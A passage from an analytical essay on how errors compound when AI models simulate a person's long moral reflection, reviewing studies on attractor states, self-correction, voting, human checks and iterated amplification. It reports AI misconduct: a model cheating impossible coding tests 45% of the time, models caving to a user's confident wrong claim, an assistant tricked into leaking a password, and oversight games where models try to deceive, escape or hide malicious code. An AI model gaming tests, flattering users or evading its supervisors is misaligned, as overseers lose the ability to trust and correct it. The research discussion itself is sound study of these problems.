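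A low slope shows only that where a chain ends depends little on where it started. If every chain ended at a random value, the slope would be 0 and the attraction would count as perfect, even though the chains ended in different places. A straight line also gives only one attractor, but the positivity of texts from the two Llama models split into two clusters. The calculated attractor for these models may lie between the clusters, where few texts end up. In a preliminary study, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through 50 agents changed in bursts, separated by phases when it didn't change. A reflection that has stopped changing for a while may therefore change again later.

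These experiments have limited bearing on Ana. Each model saw only the latest text, with no memory of earlier versions and no reason to check whether a claim was true. The measured properties were also far from moral conclusions. But the mechanism carries over, because a small bias at each step adds up to a result that nobody chose. People passing on stories have biases too, and the telephone design comes from research on human culture. A simulated Ana would match the real one only if they had the same biases.

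### Two copies in conversation

Anthropic reported a more striking end state in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes its tests of the model. When it let two copies of the model talk to each other without a task, it found a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes the result: more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophical exploration through mutual gratitude to symbols with hardly any words. In *Claude Finds God*, an interviewer speaking with Bowman and Fish described the two Claudes as entering "some sort of feedback loop". One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tendencies. That would mean L is above 1 in one direction until those tendencies can't intensify further.

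In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models. These conversations are the closest anyone has come to watching a model reflect unsupervised. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into the same kind of state within the first half, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The two Anthropic models therefore differed from each other, while models from three other companies behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5. The end state looks more like a habit of the model than a discovery.

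Later training seems to have changed the end point again. *Section 5*, an outside writer's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists less spiritual behaviour among the results of an automated audit comparing the model with two earlier ones. If a company can move the end point of a reflection by training the next version, that end point can hardly be a fact about what the people in the training data would conclude.

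Most of the conversations that Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran also changed the views the models expressed. Although they had learned no new facts, the models were afterwards more inclined to endorse moral relativism, relative truth, determinism and the idea that nature is conscious, and less inclined to explain the world mechanistically. Part of the shift came from the opening prompt, which invited them to explore freely, but the conversations changed more positions than the prompt alone did. A simulated Ana who becomes a moral relativist after 60 messages will judge the next thousand by a different standard, which is the effect represented by the second line of the drift model above.

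The drift toward relativism is an error only if a real person wouldn't drift the same way, and long conversation might make many people more relativist. The conversations also moved the models closer to human averages on a separate questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and made them more likely to respond safely to harmful requests, so not every change was for the worse. But all of these models started from their own character, so the results can't show whether a model given detailed instructions to be Ana would stay in character for 60 messages. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier study in which another model drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

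Ko and Geiping had two copies of a model debate one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy arguing in favour and the other against. The conversations began in a shared region of a mathematical space that represents the content and style of texts, then separated according to which model produced them. Repeating selected debates with different random seeds, or without assigned sides, gave a similar pattern.

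Their numerical test of the separation is weaker than it looks. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its end points and those of the nearest other model by the model's own spread, and take a result above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But the average squared distance between two groups already includes both groups' spreads, so the ratio is always above 1, even when the regions are not separate. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores, which run from 1.50 to 4.08, are below that. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation. Since the researchers removed the differences between topics before comparing the models, the regions probably reflect how each model argues more than what it concludes.

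When two different models debated, they moved towards each other, but unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and pulled its partners towards its own manner, while GPT-4.1 nano gave way easily. If different models simulated the people in CEV, some of the simulated people's influence on one another would come from the models rather than from the people they represent. If one model simulated everyone, the concern would be where that model's conversations with itself end up.

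An attractor can also be a cycle of states. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which repeated paraphrasing settled into alternating between two versions. If Ana's reflection did that, her conclusion would depend on whether T was odd or even.

### Rereading one's own mistakes

The arguments for self-correction assume that people can put a thought aside once they see it was wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 reasoning models in *Contextual Drag*. They gave each model a problem and a wrong solution, told it to check the solution before writing its own, and compared the results with the model's answers when it solved the problem from scratch. The table shows results for four of the models on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

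| Model | Correct with a fresh start | Correct after seeing one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |

The losses would be smaller on easy questions, because the researchers chose problems that the stronger open models solved only some of the time. Losses remained large even when the models were told outright that the solution was wrong. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' attempts after seeing a rejected solution resembled it in structure more than their attempts from scratch did.

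After declaring a solution wrong, the two Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than with a fresh start, but GPT-OSS-20B did not recover. Its accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote over independent attempts improved. On one set of problems, training it to start over after finding an error raised its accuracy after a wrong solution from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% for a fresh start before the training. However, the training also led it to make less use of correct solutions.

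A simulated person's state at each step includes a record of their earlier thoughts. If refuted arguments in that record keep shaping new ones, L will be higher than it would be for someone who could forget them. People show a similar effect, called anchoring, in which information keeps influencing them after they learn that it is worthless, so a simulation with no such effect would also be inaccurate. The wrong solutions barely affected the strongest model in the table, so the problem may fade as models improve, at least in mathematics.

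When a model reviews its answers, it can replace right ones with wrong ones or leave wrong ones in place. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions with and without a list of options, and let them review their answers up to five times. Without options, the models corrected many mistakes in the first one or two rounds. After that, their accuracy levelled off or fell as they increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. With options, they kept their right answers but rarely changed wrong ones.

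Reflection on values is mostly of the first kind, since part of the point is to find answers that nobody has listed. Christiano's suggestion that the person score each possible action at the end would turn the last stage into something like the second. That would probably make the outcome more stable, but these results suggest it would also preserve any mistakes the simulated person brought to that stage. The models were of moderate size, and the questions, about the meaning of pronouns and common misconceptions, had known answers, so neither pattern necessarily holds for stronger models or for ethics. Rahmani and colleagues expect that larger recent models might behave differently.

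The mistakes that better models still make may also be harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 school mathematics problems each and asked them to re-examine their wrong answers for up to three rounds.

| Model | Wrong answers | Corrected on review | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 114 (68%) | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 90 (61%) | 58 |
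| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 6 (20%) | 24 |

DeepSeek-Chat was still the most accurate model after the review, but its lead had shrunk. It made less than a fifth as many errors as GPT-3.5 before the review and a little under half as many after it. Li suggests that weaker models make arithmetic mistakes, which a review corrects, while stronger models misunderstand the problem and repeat the misunderstanding when they review it. This explanation is less certain than the error counts because the models classified their own errors. The review also covered only wrong answers, so the results leave out any right answers that a review would have spoiled.

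If the pattern held for a simulated person, a better model would reduce ε much faster than the rate of permanent mistakes, and those mistakes decide the outcome of a long reflection. The evidence is thin because it rests on 30 errors by the strongest model, whose true correction rate could be anywhere from 8% to 39%, and all three models are now old.

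## Correct errors while the simulation runs

When a simulated person's own thinking doesn't remove an error, the people running the simulation can still try to remove it from outside. Computer engineers do this with unreliable machines by running a calculation three times and taking the answer that comes up at least twice. If each run fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail is about 3ε², or three in a million when ε = 0.001.

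### Three copies and a vote

Christiano proposed a version of this for AI systems in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. He imagined a system that is trustworthy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise behaves like an adversary, and asked how several copies could form a more reliable whole. For a single decision, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run three separate copies.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
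3. Have each copy mark every proposal it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three copies are sound, so is the action. If two are bad, the vote can't help, but the probability of that is only about 3ε². Exactly one copy is bad with a probability of about 3ε. Picking one of the three proposals at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, so the group would fail with probability ε, the same as one copy alone. The vote improves on this only if the two sound copies can recognize each other or recognize a good proposal.

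The copies don't need to be very good at rejecting bad proposals. If one bad proposal among three wins 10% of the time, instead of the 33% expected by chance, the failure rate falls from ε to about 0.3ε. Three of these groups can then vote among themselves as the single copies did. If voting works equally well at every level, four rounds with 81 copies bring the failure rate below 1% of ε.

Now suppose that a simulated Ana goes wrong at one step in a thousand and never recovers. If sound copies always win when they are in the majority, these are the chances that her reflection has gone wrong by the end:

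| Arrangement | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 63% | practically certain |
| Three copies that fail independently | 0.3% | 95% |
| Five copies that fail independently | 0.001% | 1% |
| Three copies, with one failure in ten shared by all | 10% | practically certain |
| Five copies, with one failure in ten shared by all | 10% | practically certain |

Adding copies greatly reduces the risk from independent failures but doesn't protect against shared ones. The risk over a million steps stays below 1% only if no more than about one failure in 100,000 is shared.

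The copies also have to vote at every step. If three of them think separately for 1,000 steps and vote only on the conclusion, each has a 63% chance of being wrong by then. If the wrong copies agree with each other, the majority is wrong 69% of the time, which is worse than using one copy.

### A million steps without a mistake

Voting at every step has worked at this scale in at least one case. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had managed five or six discs before their success rate collapsed.

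Each call to the model made a single move. The model received a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the position it led to. The researchers kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and there is one wrong rival, then

P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

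With p = 0.999, roughly the accuracy measured for short answers, and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. The chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is then 0.1%. A lead of four votes would be enough for a 95% chance of a perfect run with a thousand times as many steps. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The formula assumes that calls fail independently, and mostly they did. When the researchers ran the same 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, one step needed 18 votes, with the right answer competing against two wrong ones. The published examples of the two wrong answers contain the same mistake. In each, the model read a peg's list of discs from the wrong end, mistook disc 14 at the bottom for the top disc, and made the same illegal move. The answers counted as different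 only because the model added the moved disc to opposite ends of the list. If the researchers had compared only the moves, the votes for the two wrong answers would have been combined.

Meyerson and colleagues reduced such shared mistakes by discarding every answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, because a model that has lost track of the problem tends to repeat the same reasoning. This filter may have helped more than a slightly more accurate model would have.

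Ana's reflection would be a much less suitable task. On the board, the position of the discs contains everything needed for the next step, and two right answers look identical. The models were also given the strategy. The researchers call following a strategy "execution" and coming up with one "insight", which they leave mostly to future work. Reflection on values seems to be mostly insight. The researchers did let models split up multiplications by themselves and vote on the splits, and with enough votes the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

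*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats groups of AI agents like error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair it. It fits the million-step result into this theory, but excludes debate between agents, whose messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong". Christiano's procedure starts with a conversation between the copies, so the theory doesn't cover it.

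### Many good answers and one bad one

Voting works only when sound copies agree, and a reflection may have many sound ways to continue. Christiano describes a system that picks at random among 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad. Three copies will give three different answers 97% of the time, and the votes won't distinguish the bad answer from the good ones. If the copies can't recognize good answers other than their own, no amount of voting will get the failure rate below 1%.

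A checker, though, can approve an answer it would not have given. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) analyses a system in which one model generates an answer and n checkers judge it separately. The answer goes out if at least k of them approve, and otherwise the generator tries again. If each checker approves good answers 73% of the time and Christiano's bad answer 21% of the time, and four out of six must approve, the bad answer makes up about one in 4,000 accepted answers instead of one in 100.

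In the experiment behind those approval rates, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem whose answer was 7, and a scripted user then replied that he was fairly sure it was 5. The model had nearly always got the problem right at first, but 62 of its 100 replies to the user gave a wrong answer. Six checkers, which saw only the problem and the final answer, cut the share of wrong answers among those accepted to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 played a customer-service assistant and gave away a secret password in 11 of 50 replies (22%) to one trick. Checking reduced this to 3.2%.

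Watts and Sokol state that four of the six checkers had to approve. But for the algebra experiment, their formula gives a failure rate of 3.7% if four approvals are required and 15.5% if three are, and they report a prediction of 15.5%. Their prediction for the password experiment also matches three approvals, so the reported results are probably for a threshold of three.

They prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with the amount of computation, provided that the answer most likely to win approval is safe. They estimate from their samples that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 110 to 160 times as much computation as a single unchecked answer. But they sampled only 100 answers in one experiment and 50 in the other, too few to reveal a bad answer that appears once in 10,000 samples and convinces nearly every checker. They concede that nobody can guarantee that the answer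 most likely to win approval is safe when the number of possible answers is astronomically large.

When the condition fails, stricter checking does harm. Suppose each checker approves Christiano's bad answer 80% of the time and good answers 73% of the time. If 20 checkers must all approve, the bad answer's share of accepted answers rises from 1% to 6%, and if 50 must, it rises to half.

Ana's simulated verdict also depends on what the checkers look for. Her real runs reach verdict A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If three perfect copies of her vote on the verdict, A wins 78% of the time, and with eleven copies it wins 92% of the time, so voting makes a perfect model too likely to reach A. Checkers who reject only what Ana would never conclude avoid this. Model 2, which reached the monstrous verdict C in 4% of its runs, would then give A in 69% and B in 31%, very close to the real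 Ana. But if the checkers' own opinions on animal farming lead each of them to approve A 80% of the time and B only 60% of the time, and four of six must approve, a model with exactly Ana's odds ends up at 79% for A.

### Plans, persuasion and time

Reflection is also a sequence of decisions, and the later ones depend on the plan behind the earlier ones. Suppose three copies of Ana propose how to spend the next month. One wants to study the brains of pigs, another to work on a farm, and the third to read about the abolition of slavery. All three ideas are sensible, but each is part of a longer plan that only the copy proposing it knows. Choosing one idea commits the group to that copy, because if it goes wrong in the second week, the others don't know how its plan was supposed to continue and can't replace it.

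Christiano's condition is that the copies can turn any private plan into a shared one that the others could carry out equally well. In software, copying the winner's entire state, including its memories, into the other two seems an easy way to do this, but it also copies any false premise the winner has picked up. All three copies then share the error, and the vote can no longer catch it.

He also assumes that the copies have roughly equal abilities. If the bad copy is much cleverer, it can vote for whichever of the two good copies' proposals has a flaw that the others can't see. A group of three contains at least one bad copy with probability about 3ε, so it gives a clever adversary three times as many opportunities as a single copy would. Copies of Ana that run on the same model should be about equally intelligent, so this is less of a worry. But some may still be more persuasive than others,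 since a copy that has turned fanatic will probably argue more confidently than one that has doubts.

In the algebra experiment, the user expressed confidence but gave no argument, and the model usually gave in. The checkers, who never heard from him, accepted wrong answers only a fifth of the time. This suggests that confidence alone may be enough to mislead Ana's copies. It would probably be safer for them to record a judgment before they talk, or for some to stay out of the conversation, though those who stay out would also miss the good arguments.

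Finally, criticizing one another's proposals leaves the copies less time to work on the question. Christiano wasn't sure that anything could make up for this loss. The loss matters most in schemes where each model learns from the last, because the group has to gain more ability than it gives up.

### Do the copies fail together?

A model with an average failure rate of 0.1% might err at random on one question in a thousand, or it might always fail on one particular question and answer the other 999 reliably. A majority vote among copies of the model nearly eliminates the random errors but doesn't help on a question that every copy gets wrong. If each copy gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 65% with three copies and 73% with nine.

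In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' errors come mostly from bias or from variance. Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They measured both by asking models the same question at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, its share was larger in the runs where a model happened to reason for longer.

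This favors voting, because averaging reduces variance. When the researchers averaged several o4-mini answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If variance makes up 80% of an error, averaging 32 answers removes about 78% of the error, and nearly all of what remains is bias. The researchers call the method impractical for actions in the real world, which nobody can undo and retry. But operators can rewind a simulated reflection as often as they like until somebody acts on the result.

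But Hägele and colleagues measured error against known right answers, and a simulated Ana can reason correctly without reasoning like Ana. The survey experiments by Park and colleagues give better evidence about likeness to a person. Their interview simulations gave such consistent answers when repeated that a vote among copies could change only a few percent of them, so most of the mismatches with the real person would remain.

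Better models may not fix this. Hägele and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, any difference between the training objective and what the developers intended will come to cause most of the error. For the simulated Ana, the two always differ, because training can reward a model for matching records of what she has said, but its task is to think what she would think in forty years.

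Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider shared errors in a related setting in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They examine a plan to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of AI is safe, and argue that agents with the same weights, training data and training process will tend to make the same mistakes. If ten of the agents' papers all rest on one theory of how models behave, together they are not much better evidence than one. Someone who counts them as independent will be far too confident, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct.

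They did not run an experiment, but they cite findings that support their argument. On programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Even if three copies decided independently, a majority would try to cheat 43% of the time, so voting does little to prevent a failure this common.

One remedy is to make the copies less alike. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt, adding noise to it or using different models. Rewording probably helps with slips like the misread list of discs. Different models would help only if they misunderstand Ana in different ways, and Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger. In the conversations that Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran, models from four companies drifted into the same kind of blissful state, so a vote among those four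 would have been unanimous.

### Going back to the real person

The real Ana can correct errors that all her copies share, which a vote among the copies can't remove. Suppose that a reflection runs for 10,000 steps and that she checks it after every 100. If no mistake is ever undone, the expected loss of T²ε/2 is 50,000,000 × ε. If her checks work, a mistake can spoil only the rest of its own 100-step block, so the expected loss is 100 × 100²ε/2, or 500,000 × ε, which is a hundred times smaller.

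A check works only if Ana notices the mistake and the operators can return the simulation to the state she would have been in without it. The table shows what happens when she misses some mistakes, for ε = 0.00001. The last column assumes that nobody checks the final conclusion.

| Checks | Steps lost | Chance that the conclusion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9.5% |
| Every 100 steps, all mistakes found | 5 | 0.1% |
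| Every 100 steps, each check finds 90% of the mistakes present | 6 | 0.1% |
| Every 100 steps, 10% of mistakes never found | 55 | 1.1% |

Missing a mistake is nearly harmless if the next check has a fresh chance of finding it. It is much worse if there are kinds of mistakes Ana can't see, because she will miss them however many times she checks.

The checks also take time. If Ana checks every simulated hour, a year of reflection needs 8,760 checks, and at an hour each they would take her more than four years of full-time work. She would also have changed by then, since each check teaches her what the simulation has been thinking. This isn't necessarily bad, because a real person who follows the whole argument is doing some of the reflection herself. But her later approvals would no longer be independent of the simulation's errors.

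### Whether she can judge what she reads

Ana becomes a worse judge as the conclusions move further from her present views. Yudkowsky considered letting the programmers look at the outcome before irrevocably starting the AI, and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have doubted whether to abolish slavery if they had known it would lead to this. He was sure that something about a good future would horrify people today.

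He nevertheless described a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no. To show how hard the job would be, he imagined the judge seeing weeping parents whose infants the AI had allowed to develop into something other than human adults, and reading wise philosophical justifications for it. He didn't expect that outcome, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right. He left open whether the AI would need a Last Judge.

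Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of simulated outcomes are monstrous, and that the judge vetoes 90% of these but also 30% of the good ones because they are shocking. The share of monstrous outcomes among those the judge accepts falls from 1% to 0.14%, but 97% of the vetoes are mistaken. The veto is probably worthwhile if the AI can simply wait or try again afterward, but it may not be otherwise.

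Frequent checks avoid some of this problem because they split a large change into many small ones. Ana might accept in a hundred stages what she would have rejected all at once. But if her standards drift a little with each approval, she will accept every stage of a change she would have refused at the beginning. Someone who hasn't followed the earlier stages could judge some of the later ones as a safeguard, though they will understand less of what they are reading.

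Ana may also agree for bad reasons. The simulation holds a lot of information about her, so it may produce arguments that persuade her whether or not they are sound. If the operators rerun each block until she approves, they select, even unintentionally, for whatever she finds convincing, just as strict checkers select for the answer they like best. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same from any system that developers train on human approval, where the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. They add that some correct arguments may rely on concepts people can't follow, and reviewers couldn't spot errors in arguments of that kind.

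The operators could measure how strongly Ana's agreement supports a conclusion by sometimes giving her a well-written case for one that the simulation did not reach. Suppose she accepts 90% of the real conclusions and 60% of the planted ones. Her approval then multiplies the odds in favour of a conclusion by only 1.5, which raises a 50% chance to 60%. If she accepts only 5% of the planted ones, her approval multiplies the odds by 18, which raises a 50% chance to about 95%. The test would overstate the evidence from her approval if the planted arguments were clumsier than the simulation's own mistakes.

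Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests for research. In one, non-experts use AI to help them judge questions to which experts know the answer. In another, one team hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them. Either could show how often people catch mistakes a little beyond their own understanding. But all such tests need somebody who knows the truth, and nobody knows whether the conclusions of a long reflection are true.

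### Stopping when the result is too uncertain

Yudkowsky's rule for the remaining cases was that a young AI should not guess. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt had to "fail visibly and safely". He expected such failures to reveal some of his own possible mistakes. For instance, if human moral judgment depended on something that no computer could reproduce, the AI would find that it couldn't predict people's judgments, and the project would fail early without doing harm.

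The rule requires a measure of chaos, which the AI can get by running many copies of the simulation. If 70 out of 100 simulated Anas reach verdict A and 30 reach B, the AI leaves the question of animal farming open and asks the real Ana. Starting the copies from slightly different states helps. When reflection enlarges gaps by 1% per step, a difference of 0.001 would in theory grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps, so the copies would scatter across all the available verdicts. No simulation can stay accurate under these conditions, but the rule handles them well because the scatter is obvious.

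Checking for scatter among the copies works badly when they all make the same mistake. In the earlier example of a simulation that leans towards B by 0.001 at every step, the simulated Ana who starts at 0.45 wrongly ends at B, and so do her neighbours at 0.44 and 0.46. Because there is no scatter, the AI would go ahead with the wrong verdict.

A stricter rule would have the operators push the simulation on purpose. If they know that the one-step error is at most 0.001, they can run the reflection again with an extra push of 0.001 in each direction. The Ana who starts at 0.45 ends at A when pushed towards A. This changes the verdict, so the AI should stop. The example has only one line to push along, but a real person's views could be wrong in thousands of directions, and the operators would have to think of the ones that matter.

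The rule also works only if the error is already small. In the same example, a push towards B of just over 0.0019 per step takes Ana there from any starting point. With an error near 0.07, the lower estimate for language models answering survey questions, the AI would stop on every question that has two possible verdicts. Stopping would be honest, but the people who built the system would be tempted to relax the rule until the AI answered some of those questions.

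Stopping also has to be safe, and whether it is depends on what the AI is doing at the time. If people have asked only for its advice, an unanswered question does little harm. It does more harm if the AI is already running things that people depend on, or if a catastrophe is near, a possibility that was one of Christiano's reasons for defining human values in this way. His formalization also leaves the AI with no defined goal if the reflection ends without any output. The simulated person would therefore need to be able to answer "undecided", and someone would have to settle in advance what the AI does given that answer.

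## Follow errors when each model is trained on the last

Amplification and distillation, the training method that grew out of HCH, repeatedly replaces the model of Ana, whereas voting, checks and stopping rules leave it unchanged. Each new model learns partly from the one before, so it can learn the earlier model's mistakes.

### One round of the loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the loop as a way to train a model on tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. With Ana as the person, it works like this:

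1. Ana takes a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of model n answer the smaller questions, each working alone.
3. Ana combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification.
4. Researchers train model n + 1 to give the same final answer directly, without Ana or the copies. This is the distillation.
5. The loop starts again with model n + 1.

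Model 0 answers at random, so Ana first answers simple questions on her own, and model 1 learns to copy her answers. With model 1's help she can answer slightly harder questions, and model 2 learns to answer those. If all goes well, a late model approximates a huge team of Anas without anyone having to run the team. It may reach its answers in a completely different way than the team would, because it learned only from questions and final answers, not from how Ana split up the questions.

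People are slow, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict how the person would split questions and combine answers. That model produced most of the training data.

Suppose Ana uses the loop to decide whether people may farm pigs. Errors can enter at every stage:

| Stage | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Ana herself | She believes a false claim about how pigs live |
| Splitting | She asks about pain and cost but not about boredom, so no copy considers it |
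| Answers from the copies | A copy repeats a mistake it learned in an earlier round |
| Combining | Every sub-answer is right, but Ana weighs them badly |
| Imitation | Model n + 1 learns to say "no" to any question that mentions pigs |

Suppose that Ana consults ten copies of the previous model, that one bad sub-answer spoils the whole answer, and that Ana and the imitation each add a new error on one question in 10,000. Model 1 is then wrong 0.02% of the time, model 2 0.22%, model 3 2.2%, model 4 20% and model 5 89%. The failure rate grows about tenfold per round at first, because each answer depends on ten answers from the previous model, and then slows as it approaches 100%. An answer from model 5 stands in for 11,111 sessions of Ana's thinking, and a mistake in any of them spoils it.

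Ana can prevent this if she notices bad sub-answers. If she catches and repairs 90% of them, the failure rate rises by just 0.02 percentage points per round. If she catches 95%, it never exceeds 0.04%. The number of copies times the share of bad answers she misses acts like the contraction factor L. The loop is stable only when this product is below 1, so she has to catch a larger share if she consults more copies.

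### Christiano's condition for progress

If Ana can't catch enough errors herself, the researchers can alternate delegation with reliability amplification, the vote among several copies. Voting reduces ability somewhat, and Christiano worked out when the added reliability is worth that loss.

A round of delegation raises ability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. A round of voting lowers ability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Cancelling the damage from one round of delegation therefore takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, and these cost Δ × log R′ / log R in ability. The loop makes progress if Δ′ is larger than this cost, or

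Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

With base-10 logarithms, the left side is the ability gained for each tenfold loss of reliability, and the right side is the ability given up to undo a tenfold loss.

Suppose that delegating to ten copies raises ability by 5 points on some scale and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while a vote lowers ability by 2 points. In the earlier example, a vote among three copies cut the failure rate to 0.3 times its old value, so R is about 3.33. The table compares this vote with a weaker one that halves the failure rate.

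| Case | Gained per tenfold loss of reliability | Paid per tenfold improvement | Net gain per round of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 3.33 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| R = 2 | 5.0 | 6.6 | −1.6 |
| R = 2, and Ana catches half of the bad sub-answers | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.4 |

In the second case the researchers can keep the failure rate constant only by making the model less able with every round.

In Christiano's best case, a vote reduces a failure rate of ε to about 3ε². A round of delegation then raises it to 30ε², which is still below ε if ε is under one in 30. If it takes two rounds of delegation to recover the ability lost in a vote, ε must be under one in 300. A reliable enough starting model therefore always makes progress in this case, and becomes more reliable as it does. With ordinary voters, R stays roughly constant, and Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that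 the condition would hold. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for a simulated person.

The condition also leaves out the new errors that Ana and the imitation add in every round. With R = 3.33 and two votes per round, the failure rate would shrink by a tenth each round without new errors. If new errors add 0.02 percentage points per round, the rate levels off at 0.2% instead of falling to zero.

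For errors that all copies share, R is 1 and log R is 0, so no gain in ability could make up for what it takes to remove them. If ten copies of a model share an error that Ana can't see, each round of delegation adds ten more chances for that error to spoil an answer.

### What people have tried

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used five small puzzles. One was to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 64. Another was to take a rule that turns each number from 1 to 64 into another number, and apply it up to 64 times. This puzzle splits easily, because applying the rule 64 times is the same as applying it 32 times and then 32 more. A hand-written program did the splitting and combining in place of a person.

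The models learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So errors don't necessarily build up when each model learns from an imperfect predecessor. But a program took Ana's place and made no mistakes in splitting or combining, and every question had an exact answer. Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

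Richard Möhn, an independent researcher with funding from Christiano, used their code but deliberately made the overseer, who splits questions and combines answers, fail. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (2020), he reported that the trained model became more reliable than the combination of overseer and copies that it learned from. This is probably because random mistakes are hard to imitate. If a teacher gives the right answer 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% among many wrong ones, a student who always gives the most common answer will be right every time. But if the teacher always makes the same mistake on the same kind of question, the student will learn that mistake.

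Möhn acknowledged that he used a tiny model on easy tasks, learned little from the work, and lost some results through his own mistakes. He had planned to study the same question with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but he left AI alignment research later in 2020.

Better numbers exist for a related chain, in which a trusted weak model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises one stronger still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in four games where one player tries to deceive or escape and a usually weaker one tries to stop it. The players were rated on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of working is the product of the chances for each step, as in LeCun's formula.

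A longer chain has smaller gaps between neighbours but more places to break. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable in general than the first supervisor, and 200 points better at escaping than the supervisor is at stopping it. If both skills rise one point for every point of general ability, their formula gives these chances of success:

| Links in the chain | Chance that all of them hold |
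|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 46% |

Using the skills they measured, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successfully supervising a model 400 points stronger, with the best number of links. The estimates ranged from 9.8% in a war game about an AI trying to escape from its developer to 51.4% in debates. Debates had the highest chance because more capable judges performed better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at fooling them. In the game of hiding malicious code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer.

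These figures are a poor guide to how often a simulated Ana would fail. They look too pessimistic for her because they assume a deliberate opponent, and she isn't trying to deceive anyone. But Engels and colleagues tested only single links and multiplied the results, and they note that dependence between links could make errors either compound or weaken. A supervisor who missed a flaw in one model may well be relying on that model, flaw included, at the next link.

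### Models that learn from models

Step 4 trains a model on answers that come largely from other models. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes the large literature on what happens when this is repeated for many generations. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that the rare parts of the original data disappear and the output becomes less diverse, which researchers call model collapse.

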